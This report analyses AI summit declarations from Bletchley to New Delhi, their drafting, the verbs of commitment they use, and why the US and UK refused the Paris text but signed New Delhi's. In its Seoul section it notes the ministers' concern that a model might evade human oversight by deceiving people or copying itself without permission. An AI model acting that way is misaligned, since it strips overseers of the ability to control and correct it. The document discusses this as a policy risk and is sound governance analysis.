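# Should AI summit hosts weaken declarations to keep the United States signed on?

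## What AI summit declarations do and what makes one weak

An AI summit declaration is a political text that governments endorse at an international summit on artificial intelligence. It creates no legal duty. The host government drafts the text and collects the endorsements. Governments have held four of these summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The next is due in Geneva in 2027.

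*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) records that the United States and the United Kingdom both refused to endorse the Paris statement, then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The American signature matters more than most because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, which gives its government the most direct authority over them. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a survey from the Indian defence institute IDSA, lists Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and Anthropic in California alone. A host can soften the text until Washington will sign, but at some point the text commits signatories to so little that the signature is worth nothing. Where that point lies depends on what a declaration can achieve and on what "weak" means.

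### How a declaration comes about

A host settles most of a declaration's wording before it knows for certain who will sign. It circulates a draft to the invited governments, revises it after they comment, and then fills in the names. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised New Delhi draft that EU officials sent to national delegations on 10 February, still had the word "number" in brackets where the count of countries would go, and listed the endorsing countries as A, B and C.

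Among signatories, the European Union offers the best-documented view of this process. It calls such a text a "non-binding instrument", and its procedure for approving one goes back to a lawsuit. In 2013 the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided on its own authority to sign an addendum to a memorandum on Swiss financial contributions. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, took the Commission to court and won in July 2016. According to the Council's lawyers in the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council must now give explicit permission to open negotiations and again to sign, even if the final text matches the negotiating mandate exactly. The judges reasoned that a decision to sign a non-binding text is always an act of policy-making in itself. The Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13*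 (2017) introduced the administrative arrangements that the EU institutions made to apply the ruling.

The procedure ran more or less as designed for the Paris summit. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to take part, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. The Commission took successive drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and the delegations discussed them and sent written comments. On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, the Commission submitted a final version that took account of the comments and asked the member states to approve it by written procedure, a vote without a meeting.

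Other summits left the EU less time. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) shows that member states had from 27 to 30 October 2023 to approve both the negotiations and the endorsement of the Bletchley text, and that all of them voted in favour. The Seoul organisers were so late in telling the Commission which documents they wanted signed that the EU merged the two approvals into one. The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) also allowed last-minute changes that did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions".

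That proviso matters to any host that has invited a reluctant great power. The host can negotiate minor wording until the last evening, but cutting a substantive passage in the final week to win one signature risks reopening a text that 27 other governments have already cleared. Any serious bargain with Washington therefore has to come early.

### What a text without legal force can do

Lawyers have recently tried to define such documents. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, is drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements, and the chair of its drafting committee presented the first five in June 2026. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) defines them as written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The committee chose "as such" carefully. Its members accepted that these agreements may still have important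 consequences, and some noted that one can be evidence of how states interpret a treaty.

One of the mundane effects AI declarations have had so far is to set an agenda. At Bletchley, governments agreed to work on a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on safety policies in each country based on those risks. Six months later in Seoul, ministers discussed an interim international scientific report on advanced AI and resolved to support further editions.

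A declaration also creates work for officials, though its effects are easily confused with those of the summit itself. Singh and colleagues attribute the founding of AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU to a "Bletchley effect". These public bodies test advanced models and study their risks. But the Bletchley Declaration didn't promise any institutes, and its nearest phrase is "developing relevant public sector capability". Britain announced its own institute at the summit, and others followed. Leaders first wrote the institutes into a declaration in Seoul, where they added an annex about linking them in a network. The British and American institutes have since changed their names and turned towards national security, but both still exist.

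Finally, a written promise gives critics something to cite. The newsletter Transformer obtained a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025 and compared it with passages from the two earlier summits. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that the draft omitted a task governments had taken on in Seoul, to identify thresholds of severe risk. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul. If ministers in Seoul had only welcomed progress, there would have been no missing task to report. It is harder to say how much such embarrassment influences a government. The French government did not answer Transformer's request for comment.

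### Four tests and a ladder of verbs

These effects suggest what to look for in a text. Four tests separate a strong declaration from a weak one:

1. Does it name specific risks, so that officials know what they are supposed to work on?
2. Does it use verbs of commitment?
3. Does it set a task with a date, so that failure is visible?
4. Does it provide for follow-up, so that someone has an occasion to ask?

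The tests resemble the criteria of a University of Toronto research group that has graded the promises of G7 summits since 1996. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) counts a sentence as a commitment only if it is precise enough to measure, concerns the future, and binds the signatories instead of telling others what they should do. It treats promises with both a target and a timetable as the most ambitious. Under the manual, "commit", "agree", "pledge" and "intend to" count as commitments, "support" and "encourage" count in some contexts, and "welcome", "note" and "recognize the importance" do not count.

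Applying this to phrases from the AI summits gives the ranking below. The Seoul wording comes from the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reprints all three Seoul texts. The two lowest-ranked phrases come from the New Delhi draft of 10 February.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What a government has promised |
|---|---|---|
| "we are committed to promoting AI education" | Seoul, ministers | To act |
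| "We intend to coordinate our efforts" | Seoul, annex on safety science | To act, in softer words |
| "We support existing and ongoing efforts" | Seoul, leaders | Perhaps something, depending on context |
| "we recognize the importance of security in AI systems" | New Delhi draft | Nothing, though it has stated a view |
| "we take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI" | New Delhi draft | Nothing, and it has stated no view |

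The weakest wording, "takes note of", has something close to an official definition. *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted by the UN General Assembly on 7 September 2001, defines both expressions as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". This definition does not govern AI summits, which take place outside the UN, but a diplomat who proposes "take note of" in place of "endorse" presumably knows the difference.

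Some evidence from the G7 suggests that governments comply more with strongly worded commitments. Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, divided commitments by whether their verbs promised more than governments were already doing. Among 21 commitments from the 1996 summit in Lyon, members' compliance averaged 78 per cent for the twelve with strong wording and 60 per cent for the nine with weak wording. The gap for 2025 looks much larger, at 78 per cent against 35, but Kirton's formula had already halved the score of every weakly worded commitment. Without the halving, the gap is 78 against about 70. The samples are small, and the G7's members are close allies. Governments may also keep strong verbs for things they have already decided to do, in which case the wording reflects their intentions but does little to change them. It would still help anyone trying to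 work out whether a signature means something.

### Bletchley and Seoul against the tests

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It easily passes the first test, because the signatories named deliberate misuse of these models and loss of control over them as risks, expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

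The declaration's verbs are reasonably strong. "We resolve to" appears four times, and the Toronto group has counted the similar phrase "we are resolved to" as a commitment in G7 texts. The actions that follow are less impressive. The governments resolved to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a research network and keep up a dialogue. The text comes closest to action where they undertook to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to judge what is appropriate. On companies, they only affirmed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged openness about plans to manage harmful capabilities.

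The Bletchley text sets no task with a date and expresses only the hope of "meeting again in 2024". That meeting, in Seoul, included some follow-up. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) planned for a few participants in the leaders' session to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. It probably helped that Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit and so was involved in asking about promises made at its own.

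The Seoul summit produced three texts of uneven strength. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the statement of intent on safety science. The declaration mentions no specific danger, only a "broad range of risks", and much of it lists what leaders support, call for or advocate. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, the most specific text of the first two summits. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

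They also said they would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk, and the model capabilities behind them, that would be severe unless someone took precautions. A threshold can turn a general worry into a line that a given model has or has not crossed. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording is more guarded. "We plan to collaborate", they wrote, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. "Plan to" is near "intend to" on the ladder, so this is a commitment of a kind, but the ministers only hoped to have proposals by that date and set no deadline for the thresholds themselves.

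Still, the ministers had named a risk, set a task and given a deadline about nine months away, so a reader in February 2025 could fairly ask where the proposals were. But no one had a duty to answer, because the ministers set up no body to receive the proposals and asked no government to report on them. Follow-up depended on whether France, as the next host, chose to put thresholds on its agenda.

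The lists of signatories suggest that more precise wording may lose some countries' support. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It attended the Seoul summit in person and joined the ministers' discussion of safety, but its name is not on their statement. Brazil and Ireland also dropped off the list, while Mexico and New Zealand joined it. The British press release gives no reason for China's absence from the list, so it is unclear whether the sharper language was the cause.

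The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and all three Seoul texts for the United States, accepting the Seoul language on weapons and human oversight. It had left office by the time France was collecting signatures for the Paris summit. In January 2025, weeks before that summit, President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 AI executive order on the grounds that it was an obstacle to American leadership, IDSA recounts.

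## Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris

France began drafting an ambitious Paris statement while Biden was still in office. Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, reported on a draft that MLex, a regulatory news service, had seen by mid-December. The organisers hoped for an international consensus on a system of AI governance and expected a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) and the network of AI safety institutes.

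Two months later almost none of this was left, and the United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign. France had already given up most of the language that would have made the statement strong, but it kept the words that reportedly bothered Washington. Paris is therefore a poor example of a host losing signatures because it insisted on a strong text.

### What France cut from the drafts

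The biggest loss from the declaration was a pledge to monitor earlier commitments. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quotes an early draft, probably the December one, in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text they only "note" those commitments. The drafters also removed mention of the work of the safety institutes' network.

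France had made both cuts by 30 January. The draft of that date, which Transformer published in full, already has the "we note" wording and does not mention the institutes. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which EU officials circulated on 7 February, is a nearly identical copy. The final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, barely differs from either.

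| Subject | Early drafts seen by MLex | 30 January | 7 February | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul commitments | "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" | "we note" | "we note" | "we note" |
| Network of safety institutes | Included | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Global governance of AI | A consensus and a new forum | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" | "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" |

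Only the sentence on governance changed in the last fortnight, and its final wording matched that of 30 January. Either France put the old wording back or two versions were in circulation. The "mapping" was probably the work of a group of 29 states, along with companies, international organisations and NGOs, that had met for seven months to look for points of consensus. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described that work under their own names. The governments that signed the final text did not mention it.

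The other late changes were small. France filled in the number of participating countries ("over 100"). Footnotes in the final version limit the statement to civil uses of AI and name the nine founding members of a new platform for "public interest AI", which is meant to support shared data, models and technical help for poorer countries.

By then the EU had cleared the text. According to the Council of the EU, the written procedure opened on 5 February and closed the next evening, with every member state in favour. Italy added a note reserving its decision on whether to join the platform, citing a lack of detail. The EU endorsed the final statement despite the change to the governance sentence, but removing "inclusive" and "sustainable" would have been a much bigger change, because both words are in the title and recur throughout the text.

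It is not publicly known who asked for the early cuts. Trump took office on 20 January, ten days before the date on the leaked draft, so France may have dropped the monitoring pledge to please the new administration. It may equally have dropped the pledge weeks earlier for its own reasons.

### What the final text asks of its signatories

The Paris statement does far worse than the Bletchley Declaration on the first of the four tests, naming risks. The only danger the signatories call a risk is AI's threat to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of the information people receive. They express concern about inequality and market concentration, and want to know more about energy use and jobs. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over advanced models.

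The governments mostly recognise, underline, commend and note, which are among the weakest verbs a declaration can use. Two passages are firmer. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, but they had already promised this in a UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. They also wrote that they "will keep addressing" the risks to information integrity. This is worded as a promise, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure whether a government had kept it.

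The statement sets no deadlines. Its most concrete plans are for observatories to study AI's energy use and its effects on work. The signatories also do not mention the risk thresholds from Seoul.

The Paris signatories offer slightly more follow-up than the ministers in Seoul did. They list four coming events, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, where they expect "to follow up on our commitments". But no government has to report anything at these events, and the list leaves out the next summit in the series, in India.

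CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, concludes that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official summit documents. This is close to right in substance, though not literally true of the statement, which uses "safety" four times and "safe" twice. None of the four mentions of "safety" gives a government anything to do. Two are in a sentence praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits, one is in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and one is in a list of topics for "global reflection".

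### What France wanted from the summit

France's choices as host suggest that a strong statement was not its priority. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, most of them relatively advanced in AI. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and added culture, the environment and access for poorer countries to the agenda. It also replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action". CSIS judges that the larger guest list made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest and investment in its AI sector. The French government announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments, which did not depend on whether Washington signed.

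The organisers also had little enthusiasm for the safety agenda, so they hardly needed American pressure to drop a monitoring pledge. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, Transformer reported. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank, describes the effect on the programme. Outside organisations hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The new International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had set in motion, was relegated to a back room.

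France's broad agenda attracted a long list of signatories, although published counts differ. The correct total is 60, made up of 58 states (counting the Vatican), the EU and the African Union Commission. The confusion began with the French presidency's first release. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) listed Estonia twice and left out Cambodia, so its 58 numbered lines covered 57 states. It also listed 13 other bodies, from the UN to the AI company Hugging Face, that are not in the corrected version. That version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the 60 names.

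CSIS and Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* both give a figure of 61, which is harder to explain. One guess is that someone added Cambodia to the first list without deleting the second entry for Estonia. By any count, dozens of countries with participants in Paris are missing from the list. RUSI notes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign.

### Vance's case and Washington's reported objections

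Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States on 11 February, the day France released the statement. He told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

Vance argued that AI would create jobs, improve health care and strengthen national security, and that restricting it now would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. He said restriction would also favour the companies already in the lead, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, political leaders should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. His main examples were European laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which he said burdens small firms with endless compliance costs and leads some of them to block EU users. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept"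 foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Vance then turned to ideological bias, mocking AI image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and promising that American systems would never restrict citizens' free speech. He had already complained that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, meant policing "so-called misinformation". His harshest warning was about authoritarian governments. He said they had exported cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, and that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country, but China was one of the statement's signatories.

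Vance said that America wanted to work with everyone present and that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. He also promised to put American workers at the centre of AI policy.

Vance's speech leaves much of the US refusal to sign unexplained. He attacked binding laws, but the Paris statement creates no legal duties, and he never mentioned it. Several of the signatories' priorities were close to his: they wanted innovation to "thrive", opposed market concentration, and hoped that AI would make workers more productive. European leaders were also moving towards him on regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised from the same stage to cut red tape, and within hours the Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, Hersey reported. Excessive regulation therefore seems unlikely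 to have been the only objection.

Vance's speech and the statement clash most clearly over information integrity. The one risk the signatories named resembles the concern about misinformation that Vance described as a route to censorship. However, the press accounts of Washington's objections do not mention the phrase "information integrity".

The only evidence of what the United States disliked in the wording comes from secondhand accounts. RUSI cites a Times report that Washington had stipulated that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. CSIS says that the Americans "reportedly chafed" at the focus on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. The Times and CSIS lists overlap, which makes them somewhat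 more credible, but neither comes from a named American official.

If the Times was right, France met one of the three demands by leaving out existential risk, which none of the published drafts mentions. Given Bouverot's views, France would probably have left it out anyway. It did not meet the other two demands. The final text has a passage on AI and energy, promotes an international discussion of AI and the environment, and cites UN resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and a UNESCO recommendation. The drafts had even moved away from the reported American position on the UN. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the latest EU documents gave UN bodies prominence and reduced the role of the OECD. The same documents scaled back expectations on human rights, job protection and the environment, so France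 was still weakening its text, but without removing what Washington reportedly wanted removed.

The refusals can hardly have surprised France. The week before the summit, Transformer published the draft and said that the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" might keep the Trump administration from signing. On 10 February, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) cited sources who said the United States was unlikely to sign. Just before the leaders met, *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*, an Agence France-Presse story in the Bangkok Post, cited media reports that neither Britain nor the United States would sign the declaration "as it stands".

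It remains unclear whether France or the United States proposed different wording, and when the Americans first made their demands. If they did so only in February, France had little room to agree because the EU had already given its approval. It is also possible that no edit, however much it weakened the text, would have persuaded the United States to sign. The administration was three weeks old, its vice president had come to announce a break with the safety agenda, and refusing to sign made that break visible.

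### Whether Britain followed Washington

Britain, unlike the United States, gave its reasons in public. Downing Street said the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Lord Vallance, a science minister, repeated both points almost word for word in a written answer of 26 February, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and another minister, Twycross (2025), did the same in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. Both ministers said that Britain agreed with much of the text.

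These complaints describe the statement accurately. It does not mention national security, and on global governance the signatories mostly take note of discussions elsewhere and repeat a promise from the UN. The complaints also fit British policy, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

They are less convincing as reasons to refuse. A government gives up little by signing a thin text, and Italy had shown that a country could record a reservation about a vague passage and still vote in favour. All five G7 members other than the United States and Britain signed. Vallance said that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team throughout, so it could have asked for more on security.

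Ministers also never identified the passages they objected to. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). Her words suggest an objection to something in the text, whereas the official reasons concern things missing from it. In April Baroness Kramer asked Vallance which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with the "precise details" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI*). The letter that Twycross sent to a different peer three months later does not specify any phrases.

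The rival explanation is that Britain refused because the United States did. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with Washington and to an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. A Labour MP told *The Guardian* that the country had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former AI Safety Institute employee, had told *Transformer* that Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign" if the Americans stayed out.

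The British government denied that it was siding with the United States. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* reported that a spokesman said "This isn't about the US" and that the communities minister Alex Norris answered "No" when Sky News asked whether Britain was siding with the new administration. Keir Starmer's spokesperson told The Guardian that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". It is hard to believe that they didn't know the position, because the press had been predicting it since at least the day before.

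At the same summit, Britain joined a coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, which is better evidence of its independence. It evidently did not share the reported American dislike of the word "sustainable". This also counts against part of Tasioulas's explanation, because a government that merely wanted lighter regulation had little reason to refuse a statement that regulates nothing.

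The most likely account combines the two explanations. British officials probably did find the text thin, but a thin text alone would rarely lead a government to break with the rest of the G7. Once the United States was not going to sign, Britain would no longer be alone in refusing, and signing risked annoying an administration it wanted to keep close. The two governments also made the same decision in New Delhi, where both signed. All of this evidence is circumstantial, and a document showing that Britain had asked for security language and been turned down would considerably strengthen the explanation that it objected to the text.

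The United States reportedly wanted the declaration to leave out diversity, the environment and the UN, while the United Kingdom wanted it to address national security. A short statement about security might have satisfied both, provided it avoided the language of existential risk. But France had invited a hundred countries to discuss inclusion and sustainability, and such a statement would have omitted most of France's own agenda.

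## How the New Delhi text was drafted and why the United States could sign it

India's declaration contains little of the language that reportedly bothered Washington in Paris. Its signatories still call for international cooperation, but they do not mention existential risk, the environment, the United Nations, diversity or inclusion, and they promise almost nothing. The evidence supports the view that India dropped the wording to win the American signature, but not that it weakened the obligations for that reason, because it had already favoured light obligations for at least a year.

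### The drafts

The EU's files are again the best source on the drafting. In mid-January 2026 the European Commission told member states that it meant to join talks on a declaration, according to the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). A working party of national officials was due to consider this on 22 January. The same working party received a revised draft on 10 February, but no earlier version appears to be public.

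Three days later officials circulated the text again for formal approval. This copy, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), matches the earlier one, including mistakes such as "In complimentarily with" and "we will work to fostering". The final version, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published, corrects the English and fills in the names. Nothing of substance changed after 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, so any bargain with Washington over the wording must have come earlier.

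### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration has seven thematic headings. Under each, the governments mention at least one initiative connected with the summit, ten in all.

| Initiative | What the governments do | How they describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | Take note | Voluntary |
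| Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and tests | Recognise | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Guidance note that goes with the Trusted AI Commons | Recognise | Voluntary |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note | Voluntary and collaborative |
| Platform on AI for social empowerment | Take note | Voluntary and collaborative |
| Guiding principles for reskilling | Take note | Voluntary |
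| Playbook on AI workforce development | Take note | No label |
| Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | Recognise | Voluntary |
| Playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | Take note | A "knowledge output" |

Only the two playbooks lack the word "voluntary", and a playbook is just a document to consult. The governments do not endorse, adopt or offer to fund any of the ten. In the conclusion, they again describe the summit's guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding".

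This wording let a government sign the declaration without backing any project, and most seem to have done so. Only 22 countries endorsed the safe and trusted AI working group's guidance note on the issues that a national AI policy should cover, according to a podcast interview with the group's chair, Balaraman Ravindran (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). The reskilling principles were endorsed by 24 countries and international organisations (Organiser, 2026). The declaration itself now has 92 endorsements.

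DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, said that the EU "reportedly" withheld support from some initiatives because it thought they duplicated UN work. No EU document confirms this. The European Commission's press release, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), and the Council's note of 13 February mention no reservations. The report is plausible, since the declaration and the initiatives had separate endorsements and the EU could endorse the first and decline the rest, but it depends on a single secondhand source.

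On the four tests, the declaration does worse than the Paris statement on three and no better on the other:

- **Specific risks:** it names none. The word "risk" does not appear, and the nearest phrase is "potential security aspects", which the governments think it important to understand better.
- **Verbs of commitment:** the firmest is in "We remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", and no one could measure whether a government had advanced an aspiration.
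- **A task with a date:** there is none, as in Paris.
- **Follow-up:** the governments "look forward to continued cooperation" but name no meeting, report or body. The Paris signatories had at least listed four events.

AI companies made somewhat more specific promises than governments did. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced during the summit, they agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultural settings. Thirteen companies signed, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank. Ravindran said that two others had declined to sign and that the organisers "kept the commitments lightweight". As Perrigo (2026) pointed out in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, the pledges did not overtly mention earlier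 summits' efforts on AI risks. Still, outsiders could check whether a company had published its statistics, while nothing the governments wrote could be checked.

### The missing words

The two declarations also differ sharply in vocabulary.

| Term | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "safety" | 4 times | 0 |
| "inclusive" | In the title and the text | 0 |
| "sustainable" | In the title and the text | 0 |
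| "human rights" | In the text | 0 |
| "governance" | In the text | 0 |
| "voluntary" | In the text | 10 times |

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safe", "inclusive", "human-centric", "ethical" or "transparent", but readers who relied on press summaries could easily have missed this. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described a draft about making AI "safe and trustworthy". Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the final text as built on "inclusive, human-centric AI development", with ethical safeguards and transparency.

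No early draft is available, but the names of the summit's working groups can be compared with the final text. The *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, from the Carnegie Endowment, lists seven groups, which correspond to the declaration's seven headings. Five of the names are essentially the same, but "inclusion for social empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "safe and trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". The changes seem deliberate, because the only two names that changed in substance were the ones containing "inclusion" and "safe".

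The Trusted AI Commons went through a similar change. DGA Group reported that it was originally called the "AI Safety Commons" and was renamed during negotiations. Better sources confirm the original name. The Indian government's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (Press Information Bureau, 9 December 2025) announced a meeting in Chennai that would discuss an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". The meeting's programme, in CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, includes a closed roundtable under that name. The draft declaration used the new name by 10 February, so the change came in those two months. No public document records who asked for it.

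The project changed less than its name. The government described shared datasets, benchmarks and "governance resources" in December, and the signatories described tools, benchmarks and "best practices" in February. They also called Ravindran's guidance note on AI governance just a "voluntary guidance note". By June the Commons lacked an adequate budget for development work, according to Ravindran, and had not yet launched publicly. A lack of money will probably limit it more than the loss of the word "safety".

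### Whether India weakened the text for Washington

DGA Group wrote that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but did not say whose. The United States is the obvious candidate, and its government had been removing the same vocabulary at home. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March 2025 the American standards agency NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

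India, on the other hand, had little reason of its own to remove "inclusive", so it probably did so for someone else. Inclusivity was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's summit address, and Perrigo saw government posters across Delhi that read "For India, AI stands for ALL INCLUSIVE". Modi had not avoided the word "governance" either. The Wire reported that in Paris he had called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards".

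Washington may not have been the only government to object. Iran, Myanmar and Russia also endorsed the text, and could have had their own reasons to prefer one that left out human rights. But the United States is known or reported to dislike the terms "safety", "inclusive" and "sustainable", and there is no comparable evidence about any other government.

The declaration's lack of commitments is a separate issue. At a briefing during the Paris summit, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that the "focus has to be primarily on innovation, and regulation currently is secondary", according to The Wire. In January 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit, IDSA argued for "accountable voluntary mechanisms". NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* noted that the declaration closely resembled the plan NDTV had reported beforehand, which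 centred on access and affordability.

Ravindran's account of his working group also fits this. He and his co-chairs from Brazil and Japan agreed "from day one" that regulation should not hold back the spread of AI, which he said was also India's stance. They argued about wording and mechanisms but never about substance. He also thought it would have been wrong to open a summit in a developing country by discussing existential risk when AI might improve basic health care and education there. He said almost none of the guidance note's supporters would have endorsed it if it had told countries what to do.

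He has an interest in defending his own work, and he was speaking after the summit. But Krishnan said much the same a year before it, just after the United States refused to sign in Paris. India most likely gave up wording it liked to satisfy Washington, and perhaps others, but not commitments, because it had never wanted many. An early draft with a deadline or a monitoring pledge would overturn this conclusion.

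### The last two days

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On Friday 20 February he told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios, 2026). He argued that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that central control would keep AI from delivering its benefits. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and said a focus on speculative risks protected incumbents and shut out developing countries.

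Kratsios accepted some rules. He said that policies to protect the public were "necessary" for people to trust AI. The administration, he said, wanted national legislation covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. He preferred rules for particular uses and sectors, adapted from existing law. Much of the rest was a sales pitch. He urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American chips and models, and announced new financing programmes and a scheme to send technical volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps.

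The same day, India and the United States concluded two agreements on the sidelines of the summit. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI and to reduce dependence on China. Kratsios and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, witnessed the signing, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). The two governments also issued a joint statement on AI as an addendum to the Pax Silica declaration. They rejected a "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulatory systems, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*.

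The summit declaration was also due that Friday, but India held it back for a day, during which more signatories joined and the wording did not change. Vaishnaw said that it already had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). He reminded reporters that the previous summit had ended with "about 60", as Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* reported.

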